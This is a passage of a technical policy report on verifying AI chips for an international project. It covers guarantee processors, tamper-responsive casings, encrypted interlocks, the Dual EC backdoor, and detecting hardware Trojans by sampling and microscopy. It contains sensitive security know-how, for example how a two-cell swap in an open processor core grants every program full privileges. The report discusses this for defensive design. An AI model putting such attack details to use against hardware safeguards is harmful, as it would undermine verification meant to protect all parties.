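- **Logs.** The device records fingerprints of the memory at random moments. Auditors later ask the developer for the full contents and for the code that explains how one state led to the next. This reveals a great deal to the auditors.
- **Automatic scanning.** Software inspects the code and patterns of use, and tries to classify the work as allowed or forbidden.
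- **Declarations.** The developer states which operations the chips will perform, and the guarantee processor checks that they match.
- **A restricted toolkit.** Developers can use the chip only through approved software, which either rules out forbidden work or makes it easy to recognise.

The same records could support more specific rules, such as a limit on the operations each member may use. Only the last three methods can keep the details private. A restricted toolkit could hinder researchers who want to try something its designers did not foresee.

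### Casings that reveal tampering or respond to it

A guarantee processor is useless if someone can cut it off from the AI chip or feed it false readings. The secure enclosure is meant to prevent this, and how strong it must be depends on what the chip's owner has promised.

A casing that reveals tampering is enough for checking claims about a chip's past work. Inspectors could use seals and constant video, as they do when monitoring nuclear material. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to do this to the seals on a large share of a datacentre's chips without anyone noticing. A casing that only reveals tampering probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, so engineers could develop it sooner.

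Promises about future work need more than a seal that shows tampering. Suppose a member has agreed never to train a model above a certain size, then decides to break the agreement openly. The other members would learn of the tampering from the broken seal, but the seal would not stop the chips from running. The enclosure would have to disable the chip before the member could remove the guarantee processor.

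This kind of casing needs sensors that keep working when the power is off. A fine electrical mesh in the walls could detect a break, and other sensors could detect radiation, lasers or sudden temperature changes. If the aim is only to protect secrets, the device can delete its keys and stop sending its regular "all OK" signal, so that staff know to investigate. To enforce a promise, it must also destroy the chip's ability to compute. Engineers could add charged capacitors to existing designs to burn out critical parts. Millions of tiny one-way switches spread through the chip would also be highly effective, but only a chipmaker could build them in. A more experimental option uses a material that melts components with a burst of heat.

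False alarms would be expensive with any of these methods. If one casing in a thousand wrongly destroyed its chip each year, a datacentre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them.

With a third type of casing, the device would measure tiny physical irregularities in the walls and calculate a secret key from them, so cutting the walls would destroy the key. This design would need no battery, but the measurement might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Losing the key would also leave the chip without its firmware, but this wouldn't reliably disable the chip, because an attacker might obtain the firmware from a dishonest employee of the manufacturer.

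The project would also have to choose whether the enclosure surrounds one chip, a rack or, in the extreme case, the whole datacentre. Large enclosures are quicker to design, but a single breach exposes many chips, and technicians cannot replace a failed part without opening the casing. The project could seal spare chips inside so that the system keeps working after a few fail. Small enclosures are harder to cool. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the enclosure must release that heat without giving attackers an opening. The cooling liquid could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat through the wall to a second loop outside.

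The best existing casings protect devices that store cryptographic keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products from IBM and Private Machines had the top rating under the American FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best current casings, but they find the cost of each additional device hard to estimate. A high cost per device would do more to deter secret training runs, which need many compromised chips, than theft, which may need only one.

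### Placing the guarantee processor on the data path

A guarantee processor that only monitors the AI chip depends on the accuracy of the readings it receives. Petrie and Aarne's stronger design, which they call an interlock, puts the processor on the only path by which data and instructions can reach the chip, so it can inspect everything that passes and block or encrypt it.

The interlock's designers can treat the AI chip as a sealed box. They need to know less about its internal workings, so they could adapt the interlock more quickly to new chips or to chips from a manufacturer that some members distrust. The interlock also shows how chips are working together. A single chip in a huge training run may seem to be doing ordinary multiplication, and only the flow of data between chips reveals the scale of the job.

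The interlock uses encryption to control that flow. Before a job starts, each guarantee processor receives a list of the chips it may communicate with, and sends its temporary key only to them. The project could also require approval from an outside body before the chips can form a group. To save time, each chip would use the same key for all its recipients, so one compromised recipient could read or forge that sender's messages. The sender could limit forgery, but not eavesdropping, by occasionally signing messages with its private key.

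Where the interlock sits determines how much it can see and how much work it has to do. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption for Nvidia's H100, a Hopper GPU, from the amount of data per second, the operations needed to encrypt each byte, and the chip's total speed:

share of computing power = (bytes per second × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

Encrypting the H100's links to other GPUs, which carry 900 billion bytes per second, would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting its connection to the wider network, which carries 128 billion bytes per second, would take about 0.5%. Encrypting all traffic to and from its memory, at 3 trillion bytes per second, would take about 11%. Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce this load, but the interlock would also have to keep up with faster chips such as Rubin, whose memory can move 22 trillion bytes per second, about seven times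 as much as the H100's.

The network card is the easiest place to start, because it already handles traffic between servers and other manufacturers can supply a replacement. Amazon uses its own network cards as a security boundary between customers. However, little of the traffic inside a 72-GPU rack would pass through a network card, because those GPUs communicate over separate links. The card could also read the chips' memory, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to falsify what it reads. Large cloud companies would also have to replace some of their own networking technology, which would probably be possible but costly.

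### Four versions, and how long they would take

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these checks to AI chips. The faster ones give weaker protection.

| Version | Where the checks run | What it takes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | On the AI chip or its circuit board | Years of work by the chipmaker | Does nothing for chips already made |
| Retrofitted hardware | On an added device or a replacement network card | Less time and less help from the chipmaker | Easier to disconnect from the AI chip |
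| Firmware | On small processors already in the server or the AI chip | An update that the component's maker must sign | Hard to audit, and open to physical attack |
| Software | In the CPU's protected zone | Little new development, open to outside firms | Can record what happened but cannot enforce rules |

Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip gives the best security because signals that stay inside the chip are much harder to alter. It also makes it harder for a supplier to divert chips before the processor goes in. But outsiders cannot easily audit checks that are spread throughout a secret design. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the checks in a separate block whose design the chipmaker could publish.

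Firmware could run on processors already in today's GPUs. Each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains between 10 and 40 small processors, one of which has full access to the rest of the GPU. A simple update could add an operating licence that needs regular renewal. Auditors would still have to trust proprietary hardware, and a skilled attacker with physical access could get unauthorised firmware past the checks on some devices.

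Early versions of the software are already available. EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are developing systems that use the protected zones in existing chips to keep signed records of how a developer trained a model. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne warned that such records would probably not withstand sophisticated attackers with unrestricted physical access. The TEE.fail attack confirmed this six months later, at a cost of less than $1,000. These systems also don't stop a developer from running other software without keeping records.

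Integrated hardware would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne allow 1–4 years to add the features to all leading chip designs, then 2.7–3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier AI, for a total of 3.7–7.9 years from when the chipmaker starts serious work. If Nvidia started in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones sometime between about September 2030 and the end of 2034. Slower growth in computing power would extend this, because old chips would remain competitive for longer. Petrie and Aarne had wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, and the SL5 task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

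These figures matter most for worldwide rules, because a cheat could keep using old chips. A project that only wanted secure chips for its own datacentres could use them as soon as the first new generation was ready, without waiting for everyone else's old chips to become obsolete.

The acceptable increase in cost depends on political will. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would tolerate 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if leaders were strongly committed. For a $10 billion datacentre, that means $100–200 million, $500 million or $2 billion. Tests suggest that confidential computing alone could exceed these limits. Nvidia's worst result would put the increase above 5%, and the largest loss that Yin and Wang measured would put it above 20%, without counting the cost of an enclosure.

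The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite is much simpler than their full design. It monitors the AI chip through detailed power measurements and does not sit on the data path. Another prototype detects changes in radio signals inside an enclosure, but its developers had tested it only with metal probes. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the full design is feasible, though they expect early versions may have to be less secure and support only simpler rules.

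In the meantime, Petrie and Aarne would combine the software records with tamper-evident seals, extra sensors and national intelligence agencies looking for attempts to cheat. Thiergart and colleagues advise organisations to approach chipmakers before a new chip's basic architecture is decided, because they will not be able to influence it afterwards.

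## How could partners who distrust each other design a chip together?

The members of an international project could not order secure chips from a trusted supplier, because they would not agree on which supplier to trust. Each would worry that whoever designed the security features had left a backdoor, a hidden weakness that the designer could use later to gain access. Inspectors who read the design might find a crude backdoor, such as a secret password, but they could miss a subtle one, which may be a single number that looks like any other.

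### The suspected backdoor in Dual EC

The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), a method of generating random numbers that the American standards agency NIST adopted in 2006. Chips use random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

Dual EC relies on two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. There is a rule for adding such points, and adding a point to itself repeatedly multiplies it by a whole number. The multiplication is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. In each round it takes its output from *s*Q and the next round's secret number from *s*P.

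Now suppose someone knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. They can see an output, which gives them *s*Q, and multiply it by *d*:

*d* × *s*Q = *s* × *d*Q = *s*P

That gives them the generator's next secret number, which lets them predict everything it produces from then on. The output leaves out 2 of the 32 bytes, but that leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try, according to *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a study of Dual EC in Juniper's network equipment.

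Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described this weakness in 2007. Whoever chose the points could have picked the secret number *d* first and calculated a matching Q. Schneier pointed out in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (2007) that the standard did not explain where its constants came from, and that nobody could prove that no one knew *d*. Reading the code would not have settled the question, because the code is the same whether or not somebody knows *d*.

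The designers could have removed the doubt by deriving Q from a published starting value through a fixed procedure. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reports that NIST's John Kelsey asked in 2004 where Q had come from. Don Johnson, who had presented the method at a NIST workshop, replied that the National Security Agency (NSA) had blocked an openly derived Q and that he was not allowed to discuss the idea in public.

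The NSA also knew more than the people checking its work. Kelsey, one of the standard's two named authors, wrote in a working draft that he had reached the limit of his competence, and asked others for help, including the NSA's mathematicians. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was meanwhile preparing its own standard, and 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved a draft without Dual EC. The United States objected to the whole document and sent a 153-page replacement that contained Dual EC, and ISO's 2005 standard included the algorithm.

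In September 2013, the New York Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST (2014) then removed Dual EC from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence.

A backdoor can also serve someone other than its author. Juniper had used Dual EC with its own choice of Q, and in December 2015 announced that it had found unauthorised code in its products. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* found that the intruder had made encrypted traffic readable just by replacing a few constants, including Q. A member that planted a backdoor in the project's chips would likewise risk someone else using it.

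### Three routes to a trusted design

Aarne and Petrie describe three ways to design flexHEG components that rival countries could trust: vet an existing design, create a new one together, or combine overlapping parts from each side.

Vetting existing products looks cheapest and fastest, because companies already sell security processors and tamper-resistant casings. But commercial designers usually plan for weaker attackers than a hostile state, and they rush to release new chips before their competitors. Buyers are poorly equipped to judge how secure a chip is. The security features may also be so closely integrated with the rest of a proprietary chip that other manufacturers cannot copy them separately. Starting from an open-source design would avoid most of these problems, but reviewers would still be looking at a finished product. They could ask the designers to justify each choice,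 but might get an unsatisfactory answer, as Kelsey did.

In a joint design, the partners would justify each choice to one another as they made it. They could discard anything that made a major participant suspicious and choose an alternative that did the same job. The NSA's point Q would have failed this test, since an openly derived point would have worked equally well. The method only works if every bloc has experts who can judge the explanations, and it is likely to be slow. A new design would also lack an established design's record of surviving years of outside attacks.

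Constantly asking partners for reasons can also damage trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes an account of a nuclear inspection exercise in which the host team asked the inspectors to justify their decisions about the equipment. The inspectors found this intrusive and controlling. When they resisted, the hosts began to doubt their sincerity. The hosts had expected an equal say, but the inspectors had not expected to explain themselves. Chip designers could avoid this quarrel by agreeing at the start that every side must explain its decisions when asked.

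Using overlapping parts takes the least cooperation. Each bloc designs and makes its own version of a component, and the device works only if the versions agree. Aarne and Petrie think this would be most practical with two blocs whose members trust their own bloc.

### Two guarantee processors in one device

Two blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and a small comparison circuit would let a job run only if both processors approved it.

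If bloc A has hidden a backdoor in its processor that approves a forbidden training run, bloc B's processor still rejects the run. The device locks because the outputs differ, so A gains nothing and draws suspicion. But A could instead program its processor to reject legitimate work when it receives a secret signal. The outputs would differ again, and A could lock every chip that the signal reached, including B's. Duplication therefore prevents either bloc from approving forbidden work alone, but it also lets either bloc stop all work on the chips it can signal.

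If the two blocs collude, their processors give matching answers and the device runs whatever they have agreed on. Other countries can therefore rely on the device only if they trust the blocs not to collude against them.

A fault can look the same as a backdoor, and a device with two processors would have about twice as many faults as a device with one. To handle temporary faults, the device could repeat the calculation and lock only if the answers still differed. It should not destroy the chip over a mismatch, since the cause will often be accidental. Adding a third processor from a third bloc would allow a majority vote, so one faulty processor could not stop the work, but any two blocs could then approve forbidden work together.

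Comparing outputs also cannot reveal a flaw in the shared specification. If the specification had called for Dual EC with the NSA's points, two honest processors starting from the same secret would have produced identical numbers, and anyone who knew *d* could have predicted them. It would be safer for each processor to generate its own random number and for the device to combine the two. If each processor must fix its number before seeing the other's, the result is unpredictable as long as at least one of them is honest.

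The comparison circuit needs protection that both blocs trust, because whoever controls the circuit can ignore the processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's casing inside the other's, so that an attacker would have to defeat both casings. They leave the details of connecting the processors to later work.

In their example, duplication raises the overhead of the security measures from 5% to 10%. They argue that this need not rule out the approach if the AI chip inside is expensive enough. By their own rough estimates, though, getting developers to accept a 10% overhead would take more than ordinary regulatory pressure.

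The blocs could also swap roles for casings. A would make the casings for B's chips and B would make those for A's, so each would want the casings it made to be as hard as possible to open. The project would have to keep each designer away from the chips its casings protect, in case it had left itself a way in. Aarne and Petrie would not swap roles for guarantee processors, because the licensing mechanism might be rigged.

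They expect the best solution to differ by component. Existing designs may be good enough for the software and the guarantee processor's circuits, which experts can check after the fact. They favour close collaboration on a new design for the casing.

### Why mathematics can check logic but not a casing

Software and digital circuits follow exact rules, so engineers can write down what a program should do and prove that it does so for every possible input. The best example is seL4, an open-source kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls everything else). It has only about 10,000–12,000 lines of code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. A proof shows that the code matches its specification, and further proofs show that the specification keeps programs from reading or altering one another's data without permission. An automatic tool checks the machine code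 against the source code, so users need not trust the compiler that translated it. Otherwise, the compiler would be a good place to hide a backdoor.

This kind of certainty takes a lot of work. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that the original proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. The effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as large would take about 100 times the work, or 1,100 person-years. Dividing it into ten independent parts could in theory reduce this to 110, though Heiser calls that kind of estimate highly optimistic. He also reports that early trials with automated tools look promising for small components. These figures are a reason to design a guarantee processor that does very little.

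A proof also holds only if its assumptions do. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists several, including that the hardware works correctly and that nobody has tampered with it. The proofs also leave out about 1,200 lines of start-up code and do not rule out leaks through the timing of operations. In July 2026, *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* announced a fix for a critical flaw that could crash even some verified versions of the kernel. The flaw was in an operation that the proofs had assumed to be correct. Version 17 followed an audit of code that the proofs do not cover, which the auditors could identify from the proofs themselves. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the problems.

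A proof also cannot show that the specification has no hidden backdoor. Even if engineers proved that a program implements Dual EC correctly, the holder of *d* could still predict its output.

A casing's security is much harder to prove mathematically. A proof that nobody could open it undetected would require a complete description of how drills, lasers, acids, X-rays and techniques not yet invented could affect its materials. Designers can only attack the casing, repair the weaknesses they find and attack it again. Failed attacks raise confidence, but they are weak evidence that the casing would withstand a state laboratory with better tools.

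### What open designs have achieved

OpenTitan shows that an open security chip can reach the market. Its designers have published the circuits of a complete root of trust, which anyone may inspect or manufacture. The project took seven years. lowRISC, a British non-profit company, maintains it, and more than 275 people have contributed code. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the first version, made by Nuvoton, was on sale in Chromebooks, and that Google expected to use it in its own datacentres later in the year.

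Two of its features would suit an international project. The chip can check its start-up software using signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. It also lets an owner take control of the device and decide when to update it, without waiting for another company to sign the update. This would help with the signing keys discussed earlier, although the members would still have to decide which of them counted as the owner.

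The German institute Fraunhofer AISEC has also attacked the chip physically. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how it exposed the bare silicon, fired lasers at it to cause errors and tried to extract keys from the signals it gave off. The institute's announcement, *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, reports that the work led to several hardening measures. Because the test tools are open too, a suspicious country could repeat the attacks in its own laboratory. However, Fraunhofer worked with Google and lowRISC, and no rival government has publicly reported repeating the attacks.

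Caliptra is closer to what an AI chip needs. It is an open root of trust that chipmakers build into their own datacentre processors, and it reuses parts developed for OpenTitan. In August 2026, the industry group behind it listed talks on Caliptra and related work, including features of version 2.2, by engineers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and Nvidia (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). One proposal would let a datacentre operator give each chip a new identity certificate, independent of the manufacturer's. Members of a project could use these certificates to recognise one another's chips without relying on Nvidia's records each time.

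These projects show that commercial rivals can agree on the design of a small security component. Their participants wanted to sell compatible products, though, and could turn to courts and contracts in a dispute. The open component also sits inside a chip whose design remains secret. Aarne and Petrie note that such projects usually have limited resources, which governments or philanthropists could easily increase. But more money may not shorten the schedule much. A new design that started in January 2027 and took as long as OpenTitan would be ready in early 2034.

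### Lessons from nuclear inspection equipment

Governments have tried to design trusted equipment together before, for checking nuclear warheads. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a warhead, while its owner must keep the details secret. An information barrier is a device that measures the object's radiation, analyses the data internally and shows only a pass or a fail. The owner fears that the device will leak secrets, and the inspectors fear that the owner has rigged it to show a pass, so each side wants to be the last to handle it before the measurement.

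The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They developed prototypes, and so did American laboratories working separately and, later, Britain and Norway. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) reports that these devices used various measurement methods and technologies, and that the lack of a common design approach had slowed progress.

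Britain and Norway began their joint project in 2007. It was the first collaboration of its kind between a country with nuclear weapons and one without, so the British could not reveal anything that might help someone build a bomb. According to the UK government, the team first designed its device around cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, in place of plutonium so that both sides could discuss every technical problem freely.

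The result was a light, battery-powered device made from standard electronic parts. It checks whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240, is above an agreed threshold, without revealing the ratio itself. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the two governments tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy, and tested the improved analysis on standard samples in 2014. After eight years, the device could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the governments had not settled how to interpret a pass or a fail outside it, when nobody could tell the inspectors what was in the container.

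Like this device, the guarantee processor takes in secret data and releases only a simple verdict, which both sides must trust. The design rules for inspection equipment also carry over well. Geelhood (2001) recommended as little software as possible, a layout that is easy to examine, full documentation and no unnecessary active parts.

An AI chip breaks most of those rules. It contains many billions of transistors and much proprietary software, and its maker redesigns it every year or two. Even the guarantee processor has a harder job than the plutonium detector, because it has to check work that changes constantly, accept new rules and survive for years with an owner who may want to defeat it. Inspectors can bring a detector for a few hours and then take it away. Britain and Norway are also close allies. Their experience is a reason to keep the guarantee processor simple, but it offers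 little hope that rivals could ever check a whole GPU this way.

### What partners could show one another

Brundage favours open designs partly because the whole security effort could be ineffective without enough outside criticism. Dual EC partly supports him, since independent researchers found its weaknesses and publicised them. But NIST kept it in the standard for years after the 2007 warning, saying it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers. Dozens of software libraries included it, and Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million to make it the default in one of them. Bernstein and colleagues found that several people had noticed the weakness by 2005, including two at the company Certicom who apparently did not report it to the standards committee.

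An international project would therefore need a rule for acting on criticism. The project should drop any design choice that a member cannot explain to the others' satisfaction, even if nobody has proved it harmful.

Secrecy is easier to justify for casings than for logic. A well-designed cryptographic circuit stays secure when everyone knows how it works, because only the keys need to be secret, but an attacker could use a drawing of a casing to find the sensors and choose where to drill. Keeping such drawings from the public would slow down criminals. It would do little to protect the members from one another, which is their main worry, because they would have helped to make the drawings. The casing therefore has to withstand somebody who knows exactly how it works.

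Trade secrets are a harder problem. A chipmaker that shared its whole design with the project would reveal it to engineers from countries that want their own competing chip industries. Petrie and Aarne expect proprietary designs to cause difficulties even when the chipmaker is willing to help. The interlock was partly meant to avoid this problem by treating the AI chip as a sealed box.

Export controls limit sharing even between willing partners. American rules cover technical information as well as finished chips, and showing a controlled design to a foreign engineer can count as an export even if the engineer is in the United States. The rules generally do not cover information freely available to the public, which is another reason to publish the guarantee processor's design. The AI chip's design would stay restricted unless governments granted licences. Some members might not be allowed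 to buy the newest chips, and Petrie and Aarne think security hardware that can be added to older chips may be especially important for them.

The partners could copy the cobalt-60 approach by building the guarantee processor and its casing around a dummy chip, with the same size, heat output and connections as a real one but no valuable circuits. This would let them discuss most of the design without exposing anyone's secrets. They would still need to share some facts about the real chip. When Britain and Norway practised an inspection in 2010, the hosts would not discuss how the warhead container was built, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals or radiation detector would work on it.

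Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that states should ask why each piece of information is secret, and consider exchanging the less dangerous pieces on equal terms while protecting them from wider disclosure. For an AI chip, the maker might share how the external connections are wired and how much heat each area gives off, but keep the arithmetic circuits secret.

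## How would members know that the chips delivered match the design?

Once the members agree on a design, they still depend on whoever manufactures it. Most companies that design advanced chips do not own a factory to make them. They send a layout file, which gives the shape and position of every transistor and wire, to a manufacturer called a foundry. The foundry turns the file into masks, which work like stencils, and uses them to print copies of the circuit on discs of silicon. Workers then test the chips, attach memory and mount them on circuit boards, often in other factories and countries.

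Somebody could change a chip's circuits between design and delivery, which engineers call inserting a hardware Trojan. The Trojan can stay inactive until it receives a particular signal, so the chip passes its ordinary tests, and no software update can remove it. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, 2026) point out that one person with access to the layout file could make the change alone, and that normal production would carry it into the finished chips. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added during manufacturing can bypass every other security feature. For instance, a compromised root of trust could sign a false attestation.

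### From the factory to the rack

Each stage gives an attacker different opportunities and calls for different checks.

| Stage | What someone could do | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Layout file and masks | Swap a few circuits, which alters every chip printed from the masks | Comparing files, locking equipment to the approved design, imaging finished chips |
| Printing | Alter the process, or make extra chips that nobody registers | Observers from each bloc, cameras, factory inspections |
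| Testing | Pass altered chips as sound | A second tester, chosen at random |
| Assembly | Add a component, or weaken the casing | Observers, X-rays, trial attempts to open the casing |
| Shipping | Replace a good chip with an altered one | Tamper-evident packaging, tests on arrival |
| Installation and use | Open the casing, or move the chip to a secret site | Video, random inspections, location checks |

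Aarne and Petrie would start in the factory that makes the guarantee processors. They suggest locking the production machines to the approved design, so that making anything else would require authorisation from the international body's representative. Cameras would run continuously, and each major bloc might keep one person on site at all times. Staff would undergo background checks for links to intelligence agencies.

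The guarantee processor could probably have its own production line. But only a few factories in the world can make the AI chip, and their other customers may not want foreign observers near their products.

Locking the machines does not help if somebody altered the layout file beforehand, so each bloc could keep its own copy of the approved layout and compare it with the file the foundry receives. Before making the masks, the foundry adjusts the layout to allow for the way light blurs very small shapes, so the observers would have to check the adjusted version too.

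Aarne and Petrie want someone other than the manufacturer to test every guarantee processor. Each chip would go to a randomly chosen testing centre, so that a dishonest factory could not send its altered chips to a dishonest tester. Each customer would also receive a random mix of devices. In a project with only a few sites, this random distribution would stop the country that hosts the factory from keeping the good chips and sending altered ones to its partners. Anyone who controlled the random numbers could still choose where the chips went, so the blocs would have to generate the numbers together.

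The chips would travel between sites in packaging that reveals tampering. The draft SL5 standard calls for tests on a sample of the AI chips on arrival. Testers would check that the rest of the server cannot read each chip's memory, and that the chip produces valid attestations and rejects unsigned firmware. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards. The tests on arrival can show that the security features work, but they are much less likely to reveal an extra circuit that does nothing until it receives a secret signal.

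Aarne and Petrie would therefore add a closer examination of a small random sample, perhaps one finished device in a thousand. Examiners would feed each sampled device many unusual inputs, try to open it to see whether it disables itself, and photograph some of the chips in enough detail to compare them with the design.

An attacker would have to defeat most of these checks at once, and Aarne and Petrie think that would be extremely difficult, even to compromise only a few chips. They expect that even an imperfect version of the system would make corrupting the factory harder than other methods of attack. Nobody has run such a system, so these expectations are untested. They would test it by inviting outside teams, including intelligence agencies, to attack the production process and rewarding those who succeed. They would also publish the procedures, since the most dangerous attackers are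 the member states, which would know the procedures anyway.

### What a sample of one in a thousand would catch

The value of sampling depends on how many devices the attacker has altered. Suppose examiners choose a fraction *p* of all devices at random, and *n* devices are compromised. Each compromised device has a 1 − *p* chance of escaping the sample, so all *n* escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

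1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie mislabel this formula in a footnote as the chance of catching none, but they interpret the result correctly. The table shows the formula's results for two sampling rates.

| Compromised devices | One in 1,000 examined | One in 100 examined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Even the lower rate could deter a secret training run, which needs many compromised chips, but sampling would almost never find a single compromised chip that could leak a model. For a 50% chance of finding it, examiners would have to test half the chips, which is impractical if the test destroys them.

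These figures also hold only if examiners always recognise a compromised device. If they recognised only half of the compromised devices they examined, the chance of catching someone who had altered 1,000 devices would fall from 63% to 39%.

How well sampling works depends on the stage at which the attack occurs. A change to the masks affects every chip printed from them. If examiners sampled one in a thousand chips from a run of 100,000, all 100 would contain the Trojan, so detection would depend only on whether the examiners could see it. Someone who swaps chips during shipping may replace only one, and the sample will probably miss it. Against that attack, the project has to rely on measures that cover every device, such as sealed packaging and tests on arrival.

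### Finding changes under a microscope

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 paper by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, provides the best public evidence on whether examiners can see a Trojan. The experiment used four real chips from successive manufacturing generations, which the industry labels in nanometres (nm), with lower numbers for smaller features. One team created ten differences between each chip and its layout file, and another team tried to find them.

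All the differences involved cells, the small standard blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. Some were extra cells where the layout showed only filler, and others were of a different type from the one in the layout. The searchers milled and etched away the silicon on the back of each chip, photographed the exposed layer with an electron microscope and joined thousands of images into one picture. Their software then lined up the picture with the layout and compared each cell with others of the same type.

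| Generation | Cells in the chip | Extra cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. Dust and debris caused 161 of them. The false alarms were manageable because a person could check a few hundred suspicious cells by hand. All three misses were on the newest chip, where the searchers found only half of the replaced cells.

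Puschner and colleagues thought that sharper images and better software would help. Dorschel and colleagues have since reanalysed the same images with a new method that compares the positions of tiny vertical connections called vias. The method found all the original changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

But the original team had placed its changes at random, and a skilled attacker would choose cells that look alike. So Dorschel and colleagues compared every pair of cells that had the same width but did different jobs. In the 28 nm generation, they found five pairs that their method could not tell apart at all. The 90 nm and 40 nm generations each had one such pair. Most of these pairs do opposite things. For example, an inverter turns a 1 into a 0, while a buffer passes the 1 on unchanged.

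To show the danger, the researchers designed a backdoor for Ibex, the open processor core that OpenTitan also uses. Swapping just two cells in the 28 nm version gave every program full privileges, so any program could read secrets or bypass the checks on start-up software. They didn't manufacture the altered chip, but existing photographs of the two types of cell show that the swap would be invisible to this kind of inspection. Testing whether an ordinary program could read protected memory would reveal the backdoor. Hiding it behind a secret trigger would require altering many more cells.

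Engineers can defend against this by identifying the look-alike pairs in advance and avoiding them in the design. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to have little effect on chip area or speed. A joint project could make this defence a design rule for the guarantee processor.

Designers can also try to leave attackers no room to add anything. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports a contest over layouts in 7 nm technology, which is much closer to that of today's AI chips. Four teams, with 23 designers in total, tried to remove weaknesses that three experts could exploit. Even the most carefully optimised layouts kept some of these weaknesses.

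All these experiments assume limits on what the attacker can do. A foundry under full hostile control could change the chemical treatment of individual transistors without changing their shape. Special microscope techniques can reveal some of these changes, but using them across a whole chip would be costly and difficult. Dorschel and colleagues think there is no practical defence against an attacker with unlimited control of the factory. Imaging therefore works best alongside the resident observers, who make such control harder to achieve.

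### Why the guarantee processor is easier to check than the AI chip

The chips in Puschner's experiment were tiny. Photographing the examined area of the 28 nm chip, slightly under one square millimetre, took 36 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph a leading AI chip of about 800 square millimetres. Inspectors could divide the work among many microscopes, but they would also need sharper images because a modern chip has smaller features. One microscope could photograph a guarantee processor of three square millimetres, made with 28 nm technology, in less than five days.

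Secrecy is another obstacle, because examiners cannot compare an AI chip with its design unless the chipmaker gives them the layout file, which is among its most valuable secrets. Without the file, they could compare sampled chips with one another. This would reveal a change made to only some chips, but not one made to all of them. The photographs used for the comparison would also expose much of the design.

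Members are therefore much more likely to be able to verify the guarantee processor than the AI chip it controls. This strengthens the case for using the guarantee processor as an interlock on the AI chip's data path. If the interlock works, a Trojan in the AI chip might corrupt the chip's calculations but would have difficulty sending the weights anywhere.

Non-destructive imaging of every chip would be better still, because it could find a single bad chip that sampling misses. But current X-ray methods either need a particle accelerator to produce the X-rays or cannot show enough detail.

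### Keeping track of chips after delivery

A chip that leaves the factory without defects can still reach someone who would misuse it. Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of who owns each chip and, ideally, where it is. Inspectors could then check randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering, and members would know whom to hold responsible for a violation. The registry would also cover datacentres, chip factories and some chipmaking machines. At a factory, for instance, inspectors would check that no production line was making unregistered AI chips.

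Some simple rules would make cheating harder:

- Chips would record when they were switched off, and their owners would have to explain the gaps, since an attacker might cut the power before opening a casing.
- Failed chips would go to a trusted facility for destruction, so that nobody could report a chip as broken and keep it.
- Tamper-resistant cameras would watch the installed chips between inspections.

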